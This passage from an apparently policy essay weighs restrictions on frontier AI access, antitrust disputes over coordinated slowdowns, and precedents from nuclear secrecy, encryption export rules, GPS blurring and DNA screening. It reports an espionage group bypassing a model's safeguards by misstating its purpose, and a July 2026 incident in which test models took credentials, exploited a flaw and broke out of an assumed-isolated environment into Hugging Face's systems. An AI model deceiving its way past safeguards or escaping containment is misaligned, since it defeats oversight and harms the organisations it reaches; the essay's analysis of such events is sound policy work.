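Delay can do permanent harm too. If a filter slows work on a drug by six months, some patients who would have lived may die. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore much stronger for a narrow limit that lasts weeks than for a broad one that lasts years.

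Supporters of filters also say that the realistic alternative to a filtered release is no release, but the company decides what the alternatives are. Anthropic could have given vetted biologists access on the first day, or launched a few weeks later with a better filter, and only Anthropic knew the drawbacks of either option.

### Do the limits stop the right people?

The espionage group got past the model's safeguards by lying about its purpose. Those safeguards are more likely to block an honest security tester who says the job is to break into a client's network. The critics' best argument is that limits based on what users say about themselves restrict honest users more than dishonest ones.

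However, the campaign shows an advantage of hosted access. Anthropic could detect the group because the group's requests passed through Anthropic's systems. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its maker would not have seen their requests.

Filters may also work better against less determined attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that fairly unskilled people can now rent a capable model and continuously run attacks that once needed experienced teams. Some of them will give up after a few refusals. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many, and the best-documented attackers did not give up.

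An incident in July 2026 strengthened the defenders' complaint. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, credits an open Chinese model with helping Hugging Face fend them off. Critics used this against Dario Amodei, who had argued that open weights don't necessarily help defenders more than attackers. One incident can't settle that question, but it shows that limits on customers don't protect against a developer's own mistakes. Woodward and Rogoyski think regulators focus too much on the terms on which companies release models and too little on how organisations contain and deploy them.

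Critics also say that limits are pointless because similar abilities soon appear elsewhere. Open-weight models follow within months, and Anthropic itself says weaker models could already reproduce the results that led to the June shutdown. This is a good reason to drop a limit once a substitute exists, but a weaker reason never to impose one, because the limit can prevent harm until then.

Those months help most if defenders use them to fix flaws. If organisations repaired a tenth of their remaining flaws each month, a five-month head start would let them repair about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, in which case a head start would achieve less than this.

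### What the companies gain and lose

Warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that frontier developers carry heavy debts relative to their income and need to keep raising money. They suggest that some announcements about dangerous models use the old sales technique of spreading "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". That may explain the tone of the warnings, but government testers have since measured much of the cyber ability the companies described.

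Restrictions also cost the companies money. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, argued that a developer recovers a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. In a passage reproduced in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*, he says that every week of delay cuts into this period. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If its newest model earned a quarter of that, a week's delay would cost about $330 million, less whatever customers spent on older models instead.

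David Sacks had defended the government's action against Fable 5, but by the end of June he was warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut President Trump's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The commercial effect of a limit depends on whom the company blocks. Anthropic annoys a paying customer when it blocks a biologist, but protects its own sales when it blocks a competitor who is copying the model.

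### Four tests of motive

Four tests can help distinguish a safety rule from a commercial one. If the danger is real, the company should be able to show measurements of it, and the rule should block roughly what was measured. The company should also restrict its own staff, or explain why they are different. It should tell users about the rule. Finally, the rule should make sense even for a company with no competitors.

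| Question | Biology filter | Distillation filter | Limit on AI research help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it track a measured danger? | Partly, and better since August | Indirectly | Anthropic was unsure how severe the risk was |
| Does the company bind itself too? | Vetted outsiders can apply for an exemption | Hardly applies | No, apart from later delays |
| Is it disclosed? | Yes | Yes | Only after protests |
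| Would a firm with no rivals want it? | Yes | Against hostile states, yes | Not in this form |

Of these restrictions, the biology filter has the strongest case as protection for the public. Anthropic had measured a relevant skill, and although that did not justify blocking an exam question about giraffes, the August update brought the filter closer to the real danger. An exemption for the company's own scientists would be defensible, because the concern is strangers with bad intentions. For the same reason, outside scientists the company has vetted should also be exempt, but the programme for them opened slowly. A company with no rivals would still want this filter, because the public would blame the company for an epidemic that began with its model.

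The distillation filter is harder to judge because copying a model creates both a security risk and a commercial loss. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that distillation helps Chinese developers stay only months behind, so criminals and intelligence services may soon have cyber abilities like those of Mythos. A copy also may not keep the original's safeguards. The commercial loss arises because a competitor who copies a model cheaply can sell it cheaply. A state laboratory with nothing to sell would still try to stop a hostile government from copying a model that writes exploits, but it would have much less reason to stop a start-up from copying the model's skill at summarising contracts.

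The limit on AI research help is the hardest restriction to justify as protecting the public. Anthropic hid it until researchers protested, and kept using its own models to speed up the research that produces their successors. Its share-sale filing describes this use as its core plan. A company with no rivals would have nobody to restrict, so if it feared that AI was speeding up AI research too much, it would have to slow its own work. Anthropic has since done some of this, delaying its staff's full use of one model and announcing a six-week delay to another. These delays set it back somewhat, but they are temporary and Anthropic decides when they end.

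The tests assess rules and can't show why a company adopted them. A company might adopt the biology filter purely to avoid lawsuits. The limit on AI research might reduce risk even if Anthropic imposed it to stay ahead, as long as the developers it hampers are less careful than Anthropic.

### The dispute over slowing down together

A joint slowdown would restrain Anthropic along with its competitors. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means for a slowdown that others could verify, in case AI began to automate AI research. They did not ask for an immediate stop, according to the technology website Notebookcheck. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the petition as companies.

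The argument for coordination is that no developer can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1, even though an enforceable agreement to slow down would give each 3.

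On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption.

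Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow their progress, which gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the public exchange of 12 September and a July statement signed by senior employees. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down.

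The plaintiffs will have to show there was an agreement. Four executives who publicly say that slower would be safer may just share an opinion, and Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he thought detailed talks were not yet legally safe. But companies can coordinate through public statements, and a promise to slow down benefits each company more if the others make it too.

Other critics worried more about smaller developers than about subscribers. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reported for NPR on 23 September that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. This concern is much more serious for a cap on everyone's training runs than for a pause by a few companies. Under a cap, the leaders would keep their customers, their revenue and any stronger models they hold in-house, while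 a challenger could not train the larger model it needed to overtake them. If only the leaders paused for six months, the best open-weight developers, who are about three months behind, would have time to catch up.

Washington was mostly hostile to an antitrust exemption. Some senators had tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration's view appears in another Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Trump had asked why the industry's leaders would seek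 regulation that he thought would bankrupt them. His view of the companies' motives is hard to reconcile with his administration's, unless regulation would ruin the companies and an exemption would rescue them.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks instead.

Antitrust experts were calmer, but most of them also saw no need for an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes seven unnamed specialists, only one of whom was open to an exemption. Most thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation, but would welcome guidance from the agencies, such as a letter from the Department of Justice stating whether it would challenge a particular plan. One pointed to a long history of industries setting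 anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Another paper argued that the usual defence of such cooperation, that it protects the public, might fail in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding, which the society had defended on the ground that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court refused to weigh safety against lost competition. It might reject an agreement to release AI models more slowly for the same reason, even if the companies were sincere about safety.

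The participants disagree much less about sharing information. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants clear legal protection for companies that work together on AI safety and cybersecurity. Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) would protect the exchange of information about misuse, but says that exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans should stay "highly suspect". This position suits the firm, which invests in start-ups that compete with the leaders. The distinction is also sensible, because companies can make each other safer by sharing news of a jailbreak and still compete, but if they agree on a release date they stop competing on speed.

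In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver implies. A company lawyer might still advise against a meeting that is probably legal. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

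### Is some market power useful?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, question the assumption, shared by most of these critics, that strengthening the leading companies would be bad. They accept that only about four companies work at the frontier, but argue that these companies can't overcharge for long because others soon offer something nearly as good for much less.

They give two reasons. Better training methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Ability also rises slowly with compute, following a power law. For example, if performance grew with the 0.1 power of compute, doubling performance would take about 1,000 times as much compute, and a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of the leader's performance.

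Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest in a "sweet spot" between monopoly and cut-throat competition. Companies need rivals to keep them working, but they also need some profit to reward expensive inventions. Patents work on the same principle. If a frontier developer earns high profits for half a year and then loses them to cheaper followers, the market may be close to ideal. So even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they might advise regulators to do "nothing, at least for now".

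By contrast, Corrigan (2025) argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that competitive markets are a key driver of innovation and that policymakers should foster them. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that after a crash like those of the railway age, dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If so, regulators who wait for clear evidence of monopoly would act too late.

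The limits on access also weaken Goldstein and Salib's argument, which depends on followers catching up quickly. Distillation helps followers keep up, so a filter that stopped it would let a leader charge high prices for longer. Goldstein and Salib dismiss the fear that popular models will pull ahead by collecting users' data, and they are probably right that such data matters less than it did. But a leader might also pull ahead by using its best model for AI research and not letting others do so.

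Konwinski worries about a different kind of power, the ability of a few companies to decide what people can do with AI. Cheap AI would not remove that worry. He compares AI to railways, electricity and the internet, which changed who could take part in economic life as well as what things cost. In his account, the internet stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built systems that anyone could use without permission, even though large telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to close them.

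Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which AI companies lack market power but are still "immensely powerful". In their 2045 scenario, four companies each have $10 trillion in revenue and together carry out about 6% of the world's economic activity. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, so each earns $100 billion, which is modest in an economy of $672 trillion. But if all four refused to help with some kind of research, low prices would not help the researchers.

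A model that matches the leading one six months later is also less useful to some users than to others. Someone who wants cheaper translation can wait for it, but a security team can't wait if its attackers already have the newest abilities.

Konwinski says that concentration also harms safety, because "Safety is error correction", and a few secretive companies will miss mistakes that a wider community would catch. His examples, medicine and aviation, both encourage open criticism but restrict who may practise. Aviation, for instance, lets anyone study a crash report but allows only licensed pilots to fly airliners. Researchers could similarly have much more freedom to examine frontier models without everyone having the right to use them unfiltered, so Konwinski's argument supports wider scrutiny more strongly than unrestricted use.

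Marciniak argues that private control of a service is most risky when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, can't easily replace its provider, can't see how the provider makes decisions, and can't get an effective review of those decisions. The risk is low for a customer who wants a contract translated, because dozens of other services can do it. But all four conditions may apply to a lone security tester whom Anthropic turns down for exploit work, if the work needs a frontier model.

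Goldstein and Salib might accept public control over such decisions, since they treat catastrophic risk as a separate question from market power and support more public governance of choices that endanger society. Their main disagreement with antimonopoly reformers is that they think AI is not a monopoly and that governments should focus on problems other than market power.

More competition would make it easier to escape good limits as well as bad ones. Within hours of Anthropic refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens.

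## How were earlier powerful technologies restricted, and how did that end?

The United States has restricted other technologies with both civilian and military uses. It relaxed its export rules on encryption in January 2000 and stopped deliberately making the civilian GPS signal less accurate that May. Its controls on nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens are still in force.

### Nuclear weapons

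The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, treated all information about atomic energy as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Quist calls this information "born classified" in *Security Classification of Information*. After the war, Congress had to decide how much of the secrecy to keep.

Scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the first bill because they feared that military oversight would jeopardise research, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. They won a civilian commission, but the law that passed still restricted information. An early draft of that law had called for releasing information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In April 1946 a Senate committee added a secrecy provision that *Liminal 1946* (2013), an essay on the nuclear secrecy blog Restricted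 Data, calls "draconian".

President Truman signed the final Act on 1 August 1946. It created a legal category called restricted data, which covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing bomb material or using it for power, unless the commission decides to release it. The government interprets this to include a bomb design that a physicist works out at home without seeing an official document.

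Britain and Canada also complained, because they had given the Manhattan Project scientists and technology and the Act barred them from getting any information in return. According to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, this caused a substantial rift with Britain, which tested its own bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project, had tested one in 1949.

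A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies run reactors under licence and let the government share more with allies, but it kept the category of restricted data. The two Acts are the only US statutes that have ever classified information, according to the edition of Quist's book on the Federation of American Scientists website. The category is still in the U.S. Code, in the subchapter *Control of Information*.

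Secrecy alone would probably not have kept the bomb from many countries. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience design a bomb from public sources, and experts judged that it would work. In 1979, the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

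The material for a nuclear bomb is much harder to get than a design. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes an industrial plant that is expensive and difficult to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, can therefore concentrate on accounting for nuclear material.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and scarcity only partly explains why. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that a country willing to accept the drawbacks could, with time and luck, have built the bomb, but that most countries weighed those drawbacks and decided not to. Restrictions on a technology are much easier to maintain when most of those excluded don't want it.

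### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of bits, can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department.

In the early 1990s American officials readily approved mass-market software for export only if its encryption keys had 40 bits or fewer. Some American companies therefore made a weaker version for export. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to find the key to a Netscape message in eight days.

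Software companies complained that the rules cost them foreign sales. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption could buy it elsewhere.

The best-known substitute was PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free e-mail encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Its keys were far too long to guess, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could take abroad and scan back into a computer.

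In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. Companies didn't have to use the chip, and few did. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could keep the strong encryption and disable the investigators' access. Only a 16-bit checksum protected that access, so a user could defeat it by trying about 65,000 values.

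Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court after the State Department held that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, the court said the rules restrained even "teaching a class" and speaking at conferences. The Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed on 6 May 1999 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), holding that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

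Bernstein had to rely on a free speech argument because courts almost never review export decisions, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that month. The article also described the ruling as unlikely to last. The court withdrew its opinion that autumn to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The case therefore left no binding precedent, much as the government's retreat in June 2026 probably left little for a court to decide about Fable 5.

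The United States relaxed its limits on exporting encryption in steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the government to recover keys. Officials dropped that condition in 1998. New rules in January 2000 let companies sell consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and let people publish encryption source code after notifying the government.

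Woodward and Rogoyski consider these controls a failure, because the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software that people could copy at almost no cost. The controls didn't stop determined foreigners, who could get PGP from 1991. But they probably did delay strong encryption in ordinary products, because most people use whatever comes with their software, and until 2000 that was often the weak version.

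The export rules on encryption also did damage that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using them. This exposed Americans too, although the weak version had been meant for foreigners.

### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the closest precedent for giving the public a weaker version of a technology while a better version is also running. Each GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite, then uses its distances from several satellites to calculate where it is.

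The US military built GPS and feared that enemies would use it to guide weapons. Under a policy called Selective Availability, it added errors to the civilian signal by varying the satellites' clocks and misstating their positions. Military receivers had keys that let them subtract the errors.

The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), part of a study that Congress ordered, shows how much accuracy this cost. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one dominates. The blurring put a typical error of 24 metres into each measured distance, while all other sources together, mainly the atmosphere, added about 8.1 metres:

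√(24² + 8.1²) ≈ 25.3 metres

The Council doubled this figure to allow for the positions of the satellites in the sky, then doubled it again to get a radius that contains about 95% of readings. The result was 101.2 metres with the blurring and 32.5 metres without it.

| Radius containing 95% of civilian readings | With blurring | Without |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council's estimate, 1995 | 101.2 m | 32.5 m |
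| Measured at Erlanger, Kentucky, on 1 and 3 May 2000 | 45.0 m | 6.3 m |

The measured values come from *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, which likens the difference to knowing which yard line you are standing on instead of only that you are somewhere in a football stadium. The station's good receiver corrected for part of the atmosphere's effect. Ordinary users could expect accuracy of 10 to 20 metres or better, according to the government's page on *Selective Availability*.

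Users found a way round the blurring because it affected all receivers in an area almost equally. A station at a precisely known location can compare its true position with its GPS position, then broadcast the difference so that nearby receivers can subtract it. This method, called differential GPS, was more accurate than the unblurred civilian signal. The blurring changed quickly, so high-precision users needed a new correction about every ten seconds, compared with every 22 minutes without the blurring.

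The Pentagon defended the policy by arguing that an enemy would probably use the simple civilian signal, and that US forces could jam or destroy any correction stations. The National Research Council replied that an enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also build a correction station, which would take less than an hour to install and would be hard to find. It added that 100-metre accuracy was already enough for a terror attack on a city. Russia's GLONASS satellites broadcast a signal without deliberate errors.

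Civilian users had to pay several hundred dollars more for a receiver that could use corrections. Lopez reported in Flight International in 1995 that foreign governments doubted they could rely on GPS at all. A forecast for the Council put sales of GPS equipment from 1994 to 2004 at $42 billion with the blurring and $64 billion without it.

Parts of the US government had the same complaint. In *GPS and the Limits of Control*, Porteous and Kaplan (2026) recount that American forces had only 550 portable military receivers when the Gulf War began in 1991, and that soldiers asked their parents to post them civilian ones. The Pentagon suspended the blurring during this shortage. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration awarded a $475 million contract for a national correction system to remove errors that the Pentagon was adding.

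The National Research Council called the blurring of GPS signals "a strategy that will ultimately fail" and recommended switching it off at once. The U.S. Congress' *Defense Authorization Conference Report* then barred it after 1 May 1996 unless the Pentagon submitted a plan for other ways to stop hostile forces from using GPS. Clinton promised in 1996 to end the blurring within ten years and ended it on 1 May 2000.

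Clinton (2000) says in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the secretary of defence recommended the change. By then the military could jam GPS in one region without blurring it for the whole world. It also kept its own encrypted signal, as the Council had advised. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the blurring feature.

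Ending the policy did not prevent rival systems, although the Council had hoped it might. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou because Washington might deny them the service. The combined cost was tens of billions of dollars. They expect frontier AI to lead to the same duplication, even among allies, because no assurance of access is fully credible.

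Porteous and Kaplan compare the blurring of GPS signals with the way Fable 5 sends some questions to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Both policies give ordinary users less than the system can do, but they differ in how users can evade them. A GPS user could recover the accurate position because the blurred signal still contained it. An answer from Opus 4.8 contains nothing of the answer Fable 5 would have given, so a user who wants Fable's answer has to get past the filter or find another supplier.

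The hidden limits on AI research that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026 were closer to the Pentagon's blurring of GPS signals, because they would have degraded the answer itself. But the Pentagon announced its policy and published the resulting accuracy, so ship captains knew to allow for the error when steering around rocks.

### Dangerous pathogens and made-to-order DNA

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Congress responded the next year by regulating transfers of the most dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, a 2002 law extended the controls to possession.

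Laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must now register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. They must keep inventories and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the background of everyone with access. About 230 institutions had registered by the early 2020s.

Scientists complain of paperwork, repeated inspections and waits for clearance. In 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that the laws had made work on anthrax and Ebola two to five times as expensive per published paper. The number of papers still rose, because the government greatly increased funding after the attacks. Without that money, the controls might well have shrunk the field.

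Vetting also offers only limited protection. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins died before any trial. If the conclusion is right, the attacker had a legitimate reason to handle the bacteria.

Registration works best when a pathogen can only come from an existing sample. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook University built a working poliovirus from DNA they had ordered by mail, which showed that a sample was no longer always necessary. Several DNA manufacturers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen orders, and the government issued voluntary guidance the following year. Companies that follow the guidance compare each ordered sequence with those of listed pathogens and check who the customer is.

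Some companies that sell synthetic DNA don't screen orders, and others screen them badly. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the order. To make screening more common, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

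DNA screening is the closest precedent for a safety classifier, because a supplier examines each request and decides whether to fill it. It faces similar problems. A strict filter raises false alarms because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless ones, and a buyer can avoid detection by splitting a suspicious order among several companies. But once a company has shipped the DNA, it can't see what the customer does with it.

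### Which controls last?

The table compares the four technologies with frontier AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption in the 1990s | GPS in the 1990s | Pathogens and DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Satellites | Live samples and DNA synthesis | Chips, mainly for training |
| Suppliers | Nine armed states | Hundreds of products | Two satellite systems | About 230 registered US institutions, many DNA makers | Three companies for the strongest public models, dozens behind them |
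| Ease of copying | Easy for designs, hard for material | Almost free | Easy to correct the signal, hard to build satellites | Microbes multiply, and many sequences are public | Almost free for published weights, difficult for hosted models |
| Ability to verify users | Inspectors can account for material | None after release | Only for holders of military keys | Good in registered laboratories, uneven for DNA buyers | Partial for hosted models, none for published weights |
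| Foreign substitutes | Need a long state programme | Plentiful | GLONASS | Foreign laboratories and suppliers, and nature | Open-weight models a few months behind |
| Scale of possible harm | A city for each weapon | Indirect, through hidden crime and spying | More accurate enemy weapons | Possibly a pandemic | Disputed, possibly catastrophic |
| Outcome | Still in force | Mostly relaxed in 2000 | Ended in 2000 | Still in force | Undecided |

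The surviving controls apply to physical things that few people need for legitimate work. A university can do excellent physics without bomb-grade uranium, and it is feasible to inspect a few hundred laboratories. But encryption could benefit anyone with an e-mail account, and GPS could benefit anyone with a boat. As more people used both technologies, the restrictions did more harm, and companies and government departments joined the opposition.

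It also matters how severe the danger is. Governments have tolerated a heavy burden on anthrax research because a mistake could kill many people. They struggled more to justify the blurring once their own advisers found that it barely hindered a capable enemy.

Controls tend to remain for years after good substitutes have made them ineffective, because they do little harm to the officials who run them. The US government relaxed its encryption rules almost nine years after PGP's release, and it stopped blurring GPS signals five years after the National Research Council had advised it to.

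Porteous and Kaplan still don't regard the blurring as a failure, because they think it bought the military time to develop regional jamming and a more secure signal of its own. They warn that lasting replacements for today's AI restrictions, such as robust evaluations and hardware that can prove what it is computing, are being developed "on the budget and timescale of a side project". For the long term, they favour refusing service to identified wrongdoers over limiting everyone.

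Frontier AI combines features of all four cases. Training a model resembles making bomb material because it depends on scarce equipment in large, visible buildings. Published weights, like PGP, can't be recalled. In January 2025, the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule didn't cover published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect.

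A hosted AI model has no good precedent. GPS blurring affected hikers and missiles equally, because the satellites broadcast one civilian signal to everyone. Anthropic can answer one user and block another, keep a record of both requests, and change its rules quickly. Of the four older technologies, only made-to-order DNA lets a supplier judge each request, and only before delivery.

This precision reduces users' privacy. A GPS receiver does not transmit, so the Pentagon never learned where civilian users were, but an AI company has to process every question to filter it.

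During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their export controls through a committee called COCOM, which restricted machines and blueprints. The June 2026 directive instead restricted access to a running service. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships. The older enforcement methods didn't fit, and an order aimed at foreigners became "tantamount to a blanket ban", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

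### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

People who want international control of AI often start with the example of nuclear technology. The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training a model to enriching uranium, because both need an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. It adds that inspectors could detect and monitor a large data centre as they do a nuclear power station.

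AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. Restricting chips is less effective than restricting uranium, because smugglers can move chips, competitors can learn to make them, and better software reduces the number a developer needs. Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, but the value of an AI model depends on how good it is.

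If AI's value depends on its quality, a country that can't obtain the best chips still gets useful AI. But chip controls can keep that country behind, which may be all they are meant to do.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a technical boundary that AI lacks. A country can run ordinary power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors know what to look for. An AI model has no separate harmful mode to look for or ban. They also point out that states ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

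Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that comparing AI to nuclear technology distorts the debate about regulation. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that both technologies carry catastrophic risks but identifies speed as the main difference, because AI has much lower barriers to entry and spreads faster.

Toner makes the most useful objection in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Toner distinguishes controls on the most advanced AI from controls on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Limits on large clusters of chips can slow the race to build the most capable AI, but they can't contain a fixed ability for long, because it soon becomes cheap to match. Toner asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary plot of soil were enough and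 inspectors had to watch every landowner.

Nuclear inspection still works in large part because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast as the computation needed for a given AI ability, which halves every eight months. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If that amount also halved every eight months, it would fall to about 3 kilograms in two years and 0.4 kilograms in four.

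Toner still sees a use for limits. The months between a frontier model and its freely available equivalent are what Toner calls an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can prepare for what attackers will soon have. Toner's suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and helping the operators of power and water systems improve their security. On this view, a limit on access should last as long as the preparations take.

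Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list but argues that a comparison can be useful without being close, for example by showing what won't work. Hatz cites researchers who favour controlling chips but acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

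One failure in Hatz's review is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control bomb material and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to one account that Hatz summarises, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The United States and China do not yet share such an interest in limiting AI, and countries that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 have reason to see an American control much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

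## What would widen access, and at what risk?

The main proposals for widening access to frontier AI solve different problems. More accurate filters, fairer vetting and a common scale for rating jailbreaks would help people who want to use an existing model. Public computing would help people who want to study or build one. Open-weight models help both groups to some extent, and new legal duties would protect customers and allied countries from being cut off. None of these six proposals would by itself change who can pay for the largest training run.

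### Narrower filters and published error rates

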